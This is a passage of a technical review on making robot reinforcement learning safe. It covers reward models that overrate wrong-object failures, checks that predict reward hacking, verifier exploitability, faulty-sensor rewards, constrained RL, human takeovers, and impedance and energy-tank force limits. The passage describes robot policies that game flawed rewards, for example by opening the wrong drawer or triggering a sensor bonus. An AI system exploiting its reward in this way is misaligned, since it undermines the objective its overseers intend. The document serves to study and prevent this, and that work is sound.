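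Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the robot's owner wants. Opryshko and colleagues define a hacking update as one that raises the training reward while lowering performance on the intended objective. If the objective is the success rate alone, the drawer policy improved. But if opening a wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the simulated policy got slightly worse, because 10.9 is more than 10.2. The loss could be much larger in a pharmacy.

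### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the starting policy's trials, which most teams would probably accept.

That figure is an average over two very different comparisons. Against failures in which the robot achieved little, Robometer got 0.914. Against wrong-object failures it got 0.539, barely better than chance. But only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong object, so

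0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

The average mostly reflects the easy cases. Training mostly eliminates these, leaving the policy with the cases that the reward model handles badly.

Luo and colleagues looked for the cause by rescoring stored trials under different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", every score fell to almost zero, so the text clearly affected the scores. But when the instruction named the top drawer, trials that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than trials that had opened the top one. Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same fault. The researchers suggest adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

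### Predicting the fault before training

The exponential rule needs only trials from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. They used a second simulated task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the target. When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was.

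The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks only where a near-red decoy always occupied the second position. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement. They fell from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped, and also fell to zero in a third arrangement that mixed near-red and blue decoys. Training on true success eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three arrangements.

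The same reasoning gives a check that a team can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy and label each trial as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score every trial with the proposed reward.
3. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the trials they could replace.

If the wrong-object failures score higher than the average trial, training will probably make them more common. This check took 120 to 512 trials in these experiments, a small fraction of one training run. It was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions beforehand. Videos from the physical arm would have shown the same risk, since the starting policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 there, compared with 0.10 across all its trials.

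The check still relies on human judgement. Someone has to think of a failure before labelling it, and then decide which trials it could replace. In the drawer task it could replace every trial, but in the cube task it could replace only the correct stacks. The rule also can only reweight what the policy already does, so it couldn't have predicted the wiggle that the Ethernet policy learned during practice.

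The method predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the drawer policy, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the actual rise averaged 10.2 over eight runs. Its predictions were closer when training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which this kind of policy turns into movements. Some of those runs also reached the collapse described in the invented example. In one, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

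### Changing the picture that the reward model scores

Gentler optimisation doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved further from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images after each simulated trial. They restored the recorded scenes, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and rendered the eight images again. In the new images, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer seemed to pull at nothing. The average score for these failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored about 0.6.

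This removed nearly all of the fault. On the drawer task, the policy did about as well as one trained on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures came to 10.8%. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back didn't help, so it was resetting the objects that fixed the fault.

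The researchers tried a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. But the starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair stops rewarding the robot for moving the wrong object but adds no penalty, and it hides the movement of other objects from the reward model. This matters for safety because a robot that opened the right drawer and knocked a glass off the cabinet would get the same score as if the glass were still standing. The method also needs a simulator that can restore a scene, so it doesn't carry over directly to practice on a physical robot.

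The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and from hardware trials of the drawer task only. The drawer policies were also weak, succeeding at most roughly 30% of the time in the main simulated runs. Under the exponential rule, a better policy should be less affected. With 90% successes, 5% wrong-object failures and the invented scores from the first table, the average score is 0.58, so an outcome scoring 0.55 would become rarer. This would not hold if the reward model scored the wrong object higher than the right one.

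### Testing how far a verifier can be exploited

Reward models are one kind of verifier. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) use this term for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, and they survey about 150 examples. The judgement can come from a person, a written rule, a learned model, or a signal inside the policy such as its uncertainty. They find that the less effort and time a verifier takes to consult, the less a high score reveals about the task. A person's judgement is closest to what the task is meant to achieve but takes time, as it did in RECAP, where people labelled every trial. A policy's uncertainty takes almost no effort to read but describes the policy more than the outcome.

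Developers usually validate a verifier by comparing its scores with human labels on a fixed set of trials. Wan and colleagues point out that this overstates its value as a training reward, because training pushes the policy towards exactly the trials that the verifier gets wrong. They propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of verifiers that played no part in it. The result is a ratio:

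share of the gain that is real = (rise in the panel's score) / (rise in the training verifier's score).

If the training score rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the panel's score from 0.30 to 0.40, the ratio is 0.5, meaning that the panel confirms half of the gain. A negative ratio means that the panel rates the policy as worse than before. The ratio becomes unstable when the training score has barely changed, so they ask developers to report both changes in score. They also recommend deliberately searching for failures that the verifier accepts, which they say roboticists have yet to do for learned verifiers.

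The drawer experiments, published a month later, supply part of what was missing. Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 when training used that score as the reward, but by only 0.062 when training used the simulator's measurement, even though the simulator's measurement led to more successes. Much of the larger rise therefore had little to do with opening the right drawer.

The panel is hard to choose because its models can make the same errors. RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures and successes the same average score, 0.95, so on a panel its scores would probably have agreed with much of Robometer's mistake. If every model on the panel relies on camera images, they can all share a blind spot, and the ratio would then look healthy only because of that shared error.

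### When hard contact corrupts the reward

Rewards can also fail because of a faulty sensor. Opryshko and colleagues built an example with Ant, a standard simulated robot with four legs. Its usual reward increases with forward speed and an upright posture and decreases with effort and contact force. They added a fault modelled on real legged robots, where heavy footfalls can overload the motion sensor and make the robot seem faster than it is. Whenever total contact force exceeded 400 and forward speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units, the reward increased by ten times the force.

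The bonus is at least 4,000 whenever it appears, so it reverses the intended penalty on hard contact. An ordinary learning algorithm learned to collect the bonus and had lower true performance than one trained without the fault. The researchers suspect that producing high forces doesn't lead to a stable way of walking. Random movement rarely triggers the fault, which appears only once the robot can run fast enough, so early trials would give an engineer little warning.

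Their remedy screens experience before the policy learns from it. When a step's reward differs clearly from a learned reward model's prediction, the program trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with that step and one without. It then scores both copies by the standards the robot has learned so far, and discards the step if the copy trained with it scores worse. With this screen, Ant performed about as well as it did without the fault, averaged over ten runs, but training took three times as long.

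The screen works because the robot first learns from data in which the fault never occurs. It would help much less with the drawer problem, because Robometer overrated wrong-object failures from the beginning and the screen would have learned to overrate them too. The Ant experiments also used the simulator itself to compare the two policies. A physical robot would need a world model accurate enough to rank them correctly, including when the robot's feet hit the ground.

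### What a camera-based score misses about force

A person watching the video could see the drawer failures, but excessive force often isn't visible. Robometer also receives only eight images from a 300-step trial, about one every 43 steps, so a spike in force between two images doesn't affect the score unless something visibly shifts or breaks.

The exponential rule can roughly predict how training will change a policy's behaviour. Suppose half of a policy's attempts to insert a plug are gentle and succeed 50% of the time, while the other half are forceful and succeed 80% of the time. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.8. The robot should therefore learn to push hard, even though force itself is not rewarded. Forceful attempts rise from 50% of the total to about 65% with β = 0.5, and to about 95% with β = 0.1.

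Adding a sense of touch doesn't change this calculation. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a Franka arm receives force and torque readings along with its camera images, but the reward still records only success or failure. The policy can use the readings to be gentle, or equally to find the push that works most often. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that check safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

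There is little direct evidence on how well adding force to the score works, though it seems an obvious improvement. The simplest version is a written rule, such as the scores Wan and colleagues describe, which measure how far a trial stayed inside a stated limit. With a limit of 20 newtons, a peak of 12 would score +8 and a peak of 26 would score −6. It is hard to decide how heavily to weigh this against success. In the plug example, gentle attempts score higher than forceful ones only if every forceful attempt loses more than 0.3, so a deduction of 0.1 is too small. Too large a deduction could teach the robot to hesitate, which makes an Ethernet connector more likely to catch.

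A learned reward model that takes in touch data might remove the need to set the weight by hand. But it would need many recorded trials that look alike and differ in force, and touch data are scarce. The drawer problem could also recur, with a high average accuracy hiding poor scores on the few trials where only the force was wrong.

A policy can exploit any force reading used in its reward. If the reward penalises force but the sensor can't register more than 50 newtons, a push of 200 newtons gets the same penalty as a push of 50. A fingertip sensor gives no reading when the robot presses with the side of its finger, so training would favour that grip if it avoided the penalty. The policy wouldn't need to represent the sensor for this to happen, because attempts in which the force went undetected would score better.

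It is probably worth keeping at least one force measurement out of the reward. Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring training with measurements that are independent of the score. When the reward comes from a camera, a wrist sensor used only for logging would be one. Its errors have little in common with those of an image model, and training gives the policy no direct incentive to keep its readings low. If peak force and success rate both climb from one version of the policy to the next, the engineers can see that forceful attempts are being rewarded and change the reward before the robot bends a prong.

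## Limiting what a robot tries while it is learning

A robot improves its policy by trying actions whose effects it can't yet predict. Reinforcement learning therefore adds randomness to the robot's movements during practice, and some of the resulting trials go wrong in ways the robot can't undo. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) call these outcomes "intervention-requiring failures" because a person has to step in, for example to replace a broken glass or fetch an object that the robot knocked out of reach. A penalty in the reward makes such failures rarer later, but it has no effect until the robot has failed at least once.

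### Putting a price on harm

Researchers usually write this problem down as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which gives each trial a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 if the robot pushes harder than 20 newtons and 0 otherwise. The policy should then

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E means the average over many trials and d is a limit that the engineers choose.

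The most common solution, the Lagrange-multiplier method, turns the limit into a price, λ. Training looks for a balance point of

E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d),

where the policy changes to raise this value and λ changes to lower it. In practice the two take turns:

1. Run a batch of trials and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update the policy as if each trial had earned its reward minus λ times its cost.
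3. Raise λ if the average cost was above d. Lower it if the cost was below d, but never below zero.
4. Repeat until the policy and the price settle.

The method searches for how heavily to weigh force against success, so nobody has to guess the weight, λ. During the search, though, the robot can exceed its limit on force. In the earlier plug example, gentle attempts succeeded 50% of the time and forceful ones 80%. Suppose that each forceful attempt counts as 1, that the limit d allows 10% of attempts to be forceful, and that λ starts at zero and changes by 0.1 times the excess over d. For simplicity, suppose also that the policy always chooses whichever kind of attempt scores higher.

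In the first round every attempt is forceful, so λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. Forceful attempts still score higher in the next three rounds. When λ reaches 0.36, gentle attempts score higher, at 0.50 to 0.44. The robot is now under the limit, so λ falls by 0.01 a round until it drops below 0.30, and then every attempt is forceful again for one round. Training settles into a cycle of ten rounds, one of them entirely forceful, so forceful attempts average exactly the 10% limit.

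Real policies change more gradually, but they swing similarly. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes the amount of unsafe behavior and the multiplier oscillating out of step with each other, so policies during training often break the limit. It borrows a remedy from industrial controllers, which also respond to the size of the current error and how fast it is changing. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the basic method may be unsuitable when safety during training is crucial, since the multiplier may be too low at any given moment.

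### What a limit on the average allows

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual guarantees for such algorithms let a cautious round cancel out a dangerous one. The guarantees therefore cover the final policy but not the robot's behaviour while it learns. Some newer algorithms have guarantees that count every violation. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) prove that the total violation under their algorithm grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so a hundred times as many trials would produce about ten times the total violation. Early trials can still exceed the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents an algorithm that stays within the limit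 in every episode, but it relies on a linear structure that contact between a plug and a socket is unlikely to have.

Even a limit that holds in every episode can apply only to the expected cost, and a low expected cost doesn't rule out a very costly trial. If a policy does no harm in 999 trials and breaks a $1,000 sensor in the next, its average cost is $1 per trial, so it satisfies a limit of $1.

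Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank constraints by strength. A hard constraint holds at every step, and a probabilistic one holds with at least a stated probability. Their weakest class includes limits on expected total cost, along with penalties that only encourage the robot to stay safe.

### Limits that apply from the first trial

In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) assumed that a policy would make mistakes in a new setting and tried to limit the damage from the early ones. Their robot starts with a low cap on the torque, or turning force, of its motors, and the cap rises only as far as it can while keeping the predicted damage acceptable.

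Let p be the share of steps in which the robot breaks a safety rule. If the worst damage from a violation is proportional to the torque cap T, the expected damage is at most p × T in suitable units, and the method tries to keep this below a limit D. After each batch of trials, it updates the policy and sets

T = D / (p + a₁ + a₂).

The allowance a₁ covers the change in the cap and is the probability that the policy commanded at least as much torque as the old cap allowed. The allowance a₂ covers the policy update and is an estimate of how much of the policy's behaviour one update can change. Held and colleagues pessimistically count all of this new behaviour as unsafe.

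With their fine-tuning settings, a₂ is about 0.13. If D is 0.5, the robot breaks the rule in 20% of steps and a₁ is 0.07, the new cap is 0.5 / (0.20 + 0.07 + 0.13) = 1.25 newton-metres. The cap also cannot rise by more than 5% per round. In simulation, leaving out either allowance pushed the expected damage above the limit. The full method also exceeded it in some trials with small batches, where chance plays a larger part.

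The researchers then had a PR2, a two-armed research robot, swirl a cup of almonds. Over 8.3 minutes it spilled 7.8 almonds on average, compared with 18.2 without torque caps. However, the real arm had so much friction that they started the cap at 1.8 newton-metres, above the D of 1.3. This removed a protection from the first batch, because the cap is supposed to start below D so that even a robot that broke the rule at every step would stay within the limit. The researchers also assumed the link between torque and damage without measuring it. A thin connector pin, for example, might bend at any torque strong enough to move the arm.

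Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, which they presented at a conference in 2019, tried to reject dangerous policies before the robot ran them. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and the uncertainty grows where data are sparse. Theirs learns how the robot's state changes after an action. For each candidate policy, the program predicts the whole trial and estimates the probability q that the robot is in a safe state at each step. The chance of a safe trial is then roughly

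q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

where T is now the number of steps. The robot runs the policy only if this product is above a threshold. Small risks add up quickly, since a 99.9% chance of safety at each of 100 steps gives only about 90% for the trial.

Their model assumes that similar states and actions lead to similar results, which often isn't true during contact.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Li and colleagues also predict trouble, but with a neural world model trained on recorded successes and failures. During practice, the model predicts the next few steps from each action the main policy proposes. If the predicted risk is too high, a recovery policy chooses the action instead. The recovery policy has learned from demonstrations how to avoid or escape near-failures. It and the world model stay fixed while the main policy learns.

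In four simulated tasks, this cut the number of trials with a failure by 43.6% on average. The worst task, pushing a fragile object around a wall, still had about 3,400 failed trials in a million steps of practice. On a real Franka arm, failures over 50 practice trials per task fell by 73.1% on average. To get the necessary data, someone had to spend 10 to 20 minutes per task deliberately steering the real arm into failures.

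The researchers also tried a Lagrangian method and two other constrained algorithms on the same pretrained policies. These earned far less reward, for instance 421 against 4,594 when pushing a puck within a boundary. The researchers suspect that the constrained algorithms pull the policy away from what it learned in pretraining. The comparison reports only reward, so the policies that earned less may still have been safer.

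Li and colleagues also offer a proof that replacing risky actions helps the policy learn. The proof assumes that safe actions score better on average than risky ones, which isn't true in the plug example, where forceful attempts succeed more often.

### Demonstrations and human takeovers

Many recent systems limit exploration more simply, by starting from demonstrations. A robot that has seen people insert a plug doesn't need to discover by trial and error that the plug belongs in the socket. HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, also lets a person take over at any moment. Luo, Xu and colleagues describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The system starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from a store of those demonstrations and the person's corrections. An impedance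 controller softens contact while the robot tries random movements.

The operator takes over often at first and less as the policy improves. After 1.5 hours of training, the robot inserted a memory card in every test trial, while a policy that only imitated people succeeded in 29% of trials. The researchers warn against long takeovers that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate future reward. The critic probably links the robot's position to a success that the person produced.

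Some robot movements happen too fast for a person to correct. For a task in which a robot uses a whip to flick a block out of a Jenga tower, researchers considered live corrections impractical and used 30 demonstrations instead. An operator would also react too late to soften a plug's impact on a faceplate.

### Small corrections to a frozen policy

The plug experiments also limited exploration by allowing only small edits to a frozen VLA's movements. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, also make use of the differences between one human correction and the next. When a person takes over, their system stores both the movement that the VLA proposed and the one the person made. A correction model learns to predict the difference, and how much people's corrections vary in each direction of movement. Training then tries to keep the edited movement close to the predicted correction, as measured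 by

average over directions of (distance from predicted correction)² / (predicted variance).

On the phone-charging task, corrections varied about three times as much in one joint of the arm as in the most consistent joint. A departure of the same size therefore counts about nine times as much in the consistent joint, and the policy can experiment more in the more variable one.

BEE enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier that depends on the situation. The policy still broke the limit regularly throughout training. Zhao and colleagues expected this because new corrections kept introducing situations where the policy disagreed with the person. The limit applies only to disagreement, so a movement could satisfy it and still press too hard. The charging task also had an absolute restriction, which allowed learning to change only the seven joints of one arm.

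With the same amount of robot data for each method, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of test trials on average, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method, RL Token from the plug experiments. Without the one simulated task, the averages on the three real tasks were 91.7% and 51.1%. RL Token has no public code, so the BEE researchers wrote their own version. On phone charging, RL Token succeeded in 58.3% of trials, compared with 90% for the policy it started from, but it reached 96.7% with about three times the data. The gap between the two methods therefore partly reflects how quickly they learn.

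HIL-SERL never succeeded on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, even though a human operator controlled the robot for more than 90% of training. It starts without a pretrained vision-language-action model, and a few dozen practice trials were far too few for it to learn tasks lasting up to a minute.

### Replacing the person with software

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), software handles most takeovers, though a person can still override everything. A learned scheduler gives control to the practising policy or to one of two helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and the other runs a program built for the task from basic motions. Calling a helper reduces the scheduler's reward, which discourages unnecessary help.

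Across five real tasks, people controlled the robot in 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. On the USB task, that was about 17 seconds of a 29-minute run. The final policies succeeded in 89.67% of test trials, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. But the robot had some form of assistance in 56.04% of training steps, slightly more than with HIL-SERL, so the helpers saved human labour without giving the policy more practice on its own.

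They also took work to prepare. When the researchers removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. A person who controls the robot for 17 seconds may still have to watch it for the whole half hour, because nobody knows in advance when that person will need to take control.

### Success is not a measure of damage

BEE and UniIntervene++ report how often the robot succeeded and how much people intervened, but not the peak force or any damage during training. UniIntervene++ does record force statistics, which its scheduler uses to choose a controller. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which also studies learning with human corrections, evaluates success, human intervention and efficiency. HIL-SERL mainly reports success rates and completion times. It also cites the fact that the computer the robot assembled booted up as evidence that training hadn't damaged the delicate parts. This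 is a useful check, but a computer can boot with scratched contacts or a weakened socket.

Li and colleagues count failures, but they treat every collision with the wall as damage without checking whether the object was damaged. Counting spilled almonds comes closest to measuring damage directly.

An intervention rate is a poor substitute for such a count because it falls when the operator becomes more tolerant as well as when the robot becomes safer. A takeover just after the prong bends also counts the same as one just before. A team that logs wrist force, as suggested earlier, could also publish the peak force for every training trial, including those in which a person took over.

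### How many near-failures a robot needs

Keeping the robot away from every near-failure could make it less safe later, because it would have no data on how to recover from one. Zhang and colleagues say that safety lags behind in VLAs partly because few failures and near misses are recorded. Li and colleagues note that safety constraints often take effect too early in training, which limits exploration.

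The people running these systems have found that it helps to limit how much they assist the robot. Luo and colleagues report that HIL-SERL learns faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. Lin and colleagues set aside periods of practice in which the policy gets no automatic help, lengthening them after repeated good progress and shortening them after a safety failure. In a task where the robot moves a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% over training.

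Human corrections can supply some of the missing experience, since they often begin when the robot is already in trouble. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions a method called RaC that learns recovery directly from these corrections. But the data depend on when the operator steps in. If the operator always takes over before the plug touches the rim, the data contain no jams. The Ethernet policy might never have learned its wiggle if someone had taken over after every failed push. A direct test would train one copy of a policy with early takeovers and another with late ones, then start both from jammed positions without operator help.

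Until someone runs that test, the best compromise is probably to let the robot fail where failure does little damage, with spare connectors and a low torque cap. Many teams already have their robots practise in an isolated area for this reason. But Held and colleagues point out that a robot that will later work beside people doesn't meet any there, so its behaviour around them remains untested.

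## Limiting force, speed and energy during contact

Most learned policies send targets to a conventional controller, which drives the robot's motors. Because engineers wrote that controller, they can calculate the most it will do in response to any target. A limit set in the controller applies from the first day of practice and still applies after an untested update to the policy.

### A spring between the policy and the motors

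Along one direction, an impedance controller computes the force

F = k × (target position − actual position) − d × speed,

where k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and d the damping, which slows the gripper down.

Suppose a policy wrongly places the target 2 cm inside a rigid tabletop. The gripper comes to rest on the surface with the spring still stretched by 2 cm. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre (N/m), the steady force is 500 × 0.02 = 10 newtons. At 5,000 N/m, the same mistake produces 100 newtons.

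The controller can also keep the target within a set distance of the gripper. The steady force then can't exceed the stiffness times that distance, whatever the policy outputs. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for assembly tasks, varying the stiffness and the distance in training so that the largest force the controller can command lies between 6.4 and 20 newtons.

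### Why a soft arm can still hit hard

This cap doesn't limit an impact, because a moving arm already carries energy when it arrives. Let m be the arm's effective mass, meaning the mass that the struck surface has to stop. It depends on the arm's posture and includes any tool. The surface gives slightly, like a spring with its own contact stiffness c, and the force peaks when all the arm's kinetic energy has gone into compressing that spring by a distance x:

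½mv² = ½cx², so x = v√(m/c) and F = cx = v√(mc).

If an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 0.5 metres per second hits a surface with a contact stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the peak force is 0.5 × √300,000, or about 274 newtons, and the surface compresses by less than 4 millimetres. A controller with the 10-newton cap would hardly change this peak, since its own spring adds at most 10 newtons. The formula ignores energy losses and assumes that the struck object stays in place. The peak would be lower if the object could move away.

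Turning the formula round gives a speed limit:

v ≤ F_max / √(mc).

To keep the force of this impact below 50 newtons, the arm could move no faster than about 9 centimetres per second. A heavy tool that raised the effective mass to 16 kg would halve that limit. A speed cap therefore protects people and objects only up to a stated effective mass. Padding that made the contact ten times less stiff would cut the force from 274 newtons to about 87.

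Braking after the arm makes contact comes too late to prevent the first peak. In the example, the force passes 25 newtons in less than a millisecond and peaks after about 11 milliseconds. A monitor that reads the force 250 times a second might not get its first reading until 4 milliseconds after contact, when the force is already 143 newtons. Noseworthy and colleagues' policies set a new target only 15 times a second, so they couldn't respond until the peak had passed. Zhang and colleagues recommend slowing the arm before an expected contact and limiting the force's size, its rate of increase and its total over time.

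### Giving the controller an energy budget

Since the impact depends on kinetic energy, engineers can also limit energy directly. An energy tank is a running account, kept in software, of how much energy the controller may still release. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, describe a version that works with any learned policy:

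1. Engineers set a starting budget in joules.
2. At each control step, the program multiplies each motor's torque by the angle its joint turned and adds up the results. This is the energy that the motors put into the arm.
3. It subtracts that energy from the budget. If the arm pushes energy back into the motors, the budget stays the same.
4. Once the budget falls to a small reserve, the program replaces the policy's torques with zero.

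Limiting the robot's energy is meant to make it passive, which means that it can't keep feeding energy into whatever it touches. Without passivity, an arm could bounce harder and harder against a stiff surface. The guarantee doesn't require a model of the surface, which makes it attractive for contact.

Zero torque isn't quite a stop, however. The arm coasts and then sags under its own weight unless brakes or a separate gravity controller hold it up. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, reduce the command gradually instead. They multiply it by the smallest of

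1, (power limit / requested power) and (remaining energy / energy requested for this step).

A command that would deliver 10 watts under a 5-watt limit is therefore halved.

The size of the budget matters because even 2 joules can accelerate the 4 kg arm to 1 metre per second, and the impact would then reach 548 newtons. By comparison, a push of 10 newtons over 5 centimetres takes 0.5 joules. Zanella and colleagues warn that an overfilled tank satisfies the formal definition of passivity but provides no practical safety. They recommend running the policy normally many times and setting the budget slightly above the most energy it used. If the tank then runs out, that also indicates that something unusual has happened. In their simulated door-opening test, the tank stopped a policy disturbed by an outside force once it had used the budget, whereas without the tank the policy kept using energy.

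Zanella and colleagues also trained a policy on a simulated pendulum with the tank active, ending each trial when the energy budget ran out. The policy learned more slowly than one without a tank but reached about the same score. At its worst, the policy without a tank used almost 50 times as much energy during training. They advise against negative rewards here, because a policy that loses points at every step could learn to waste energy to end the trial early. The drawer-opening robot escaped its step penalty through the same kind of loophole.

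An energy tank does not limit steady force. Energy is force times distance, so an arm that presses on something without moving it takes no energy from the tank. The arm could hold a trapped hand against a table with 100 newtons indefinitely without draining the tank. A robot with a tank therefore still needs the cap on stiffness and target distance.

Huang and colleagues tested their version on a real Franka arm, which slid a plastic cylinder through a one-metre maze by touch alone. A policy that adjusts a smooth path for the whole movement succeeded in 89% of trials and kept its force below 8.5 newtons 95% of the time. A policy that chooses a new velocity at every step succeeded in 60% of trials, and the corresponding force was 11.2 newtons. Both had the tank, so the difference comes from the policies. The second policy was jerkier and triggered the tank more often, which made the arm hesitate.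 Huang and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran. Measured power exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time with the smoother policy and 3.1% with the other, so scaling the commands didn't fully enforce the limit on the physical arm.

### When a learned model chooses the stiffness

A fixed stiffness is rarely ideal for a whole task. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) has a VLA propose the stiffness and damping, since the VLA can recognise the object and the stage of the task. However, changing the stiffness can add energy. If it jumps from 500 to 2,000 N/m while the target is 2 cm away, the imaginary spring gains ½ × 1,500 × 0.02² = 0.3 joules before anything moves.

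Their protective layer draws the energy for every such increase from an energy tank and applies only as much of the change as the energy budget allows. It also limits stiffness to 2,000 N/m. A separate monitor slows the arm to 40% of its speed when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stops it at 25 newtons. They list no default threshold for force along the connector's axis, the direction of insertion.

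The passivity check reduced the share of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals that broke the passivity condition from 50.5% to zero. But Cao and colleagues point out that passivity limits the exchange of energy, not the peak force. In 192 simulated insertions, their system never broke the passivity condition but exceeded the force or torque limits in about 5% of trials.

On a real arm, the system inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for a conventional controller with an energy tank and 11 for a version of the protective layer without the VLA's knowledge of the task. Force stayed below the warning threshold in every trial, so using the VLA caused no force violations. However, this also means the trials didn't test whether the monitor works in a hard collision.

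### Policies that respond to force

A strict cap can make a job impossible, so it helps if the policy itself can learn to use less force. Noseworthy and colleagues give their policy the measured contact force and a force threshold as inputs. In simulated training, the reward falls in proportion to how far the force exceeds the threshold. The threshold varies from trial to trial, so an operator can later choose a value without retraining the policy.

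They compared it on a real Franka arm with an earlier method, IndustReal, and with a baseline that lacked the force input, the penalty and the randomised physics. Each table cell shows the success rate and the average peak force over 45 trials.

| Task | FORGE | Baseline | IndustReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an 8 mm peg | 84%, 12.8 N | 64%, 17.9 N | 82%, 21.2 N |
| Meshing a gear | 98%, 15.1 N | 69%, 18.3 N | 87%, 20.5 N |
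| Threading a nut | 69%, 14.5 N | 40%, 17.3 N | 36%, 22.3 N |

Gentler policies did better here partly because hard contact made parts slip in the gripper. Softening the controller alone worked less well. On the peg task, a policy trained without the force penalty and run at low stiffness had an even lower peak force, 11.9 newtons, but succeeded in only 64% of trials.

The threshold is enforced through a penalty during training, so the policy can still exceed it. In the researchers' test on a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 newtons to close, the program started with a threshold of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 whenever the policy didn't report success. The buckle closed in all ten runs, nine times on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 newtons. In the other run it closed on the second attempt, when the threshold was 12.5, so the policy had probably pushed harder than its setting.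 Automatic increases can also make the robot press harder in the wrong place, for example when a plug is failing because it rests on the faceplate. The program should therefore not be able to change the controller's own cap.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a force penalty with fixed limits for a robot that pushes a wooden block across a table. The policy loses 1 point for every step before the block reaches its goal and another 0.2 for every step with a force of 50 newtons or more. It therefore scores higher with a shove that saves one step, even if the force exceeds 50 newtons for three steps. The fixed limits, which matter more for safety, cap the gripper's speed at 0.1 metres per second and trigger an emergency stop if a joint's torque gets too high. With the mass and stiffness used earlier, an impact at that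 speed would peak at about 55 newtons.

The researchers ran 20 simulated and 10 real trials for each of four strategies. They report higher success with force sensing in both settings, but they show the success rates only in a plot, without exact figures, and don't report peak forces. With ten real trials per strategy, a difference of two or three successes could easily be due to chance.

### Skin that reacts to a collision

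Sensors over a robot's whole arm can detect and locate contacts that a wrist sensor misses, such as the robot's elbow hitting someone's shoulder. *A Hierarchical Framework for Robot Safety using Whole-body Tactile Sensors* (Jiang and Wong, 2024) describes one such skin. When a sensor's reading passes a threshold, the arm moves that patch of skin away from the contact, by a distance proportional to the force. If several sensors react at once, the strongest contact takes priority.

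Their system also learns where contact is likely and slows the arm as it approaches. If the predicted chance of contact is 80%, the speed towards the surface drops to 20% of its original value and the speed along the surface rises to 180%. The faster movement along the surface helps the arm slide past an obstacle, but could be unwelcome if the obstacle is a person.

In one demonstration, an arm handing parts to a worker bumped into the worker and drew back. In another, someone touched the arm from above, and it moved down and stopped before it hit the desk. Jiang and Wong give no trial counts or peak forces for these demonstrations. The main benefit of such a skin is that the arm doesn't keep pressing after contact. Based on the impact calculation, it probably does little to reduce the first force peak, which is over within milliseconds.

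### Contact limits in the safety standards

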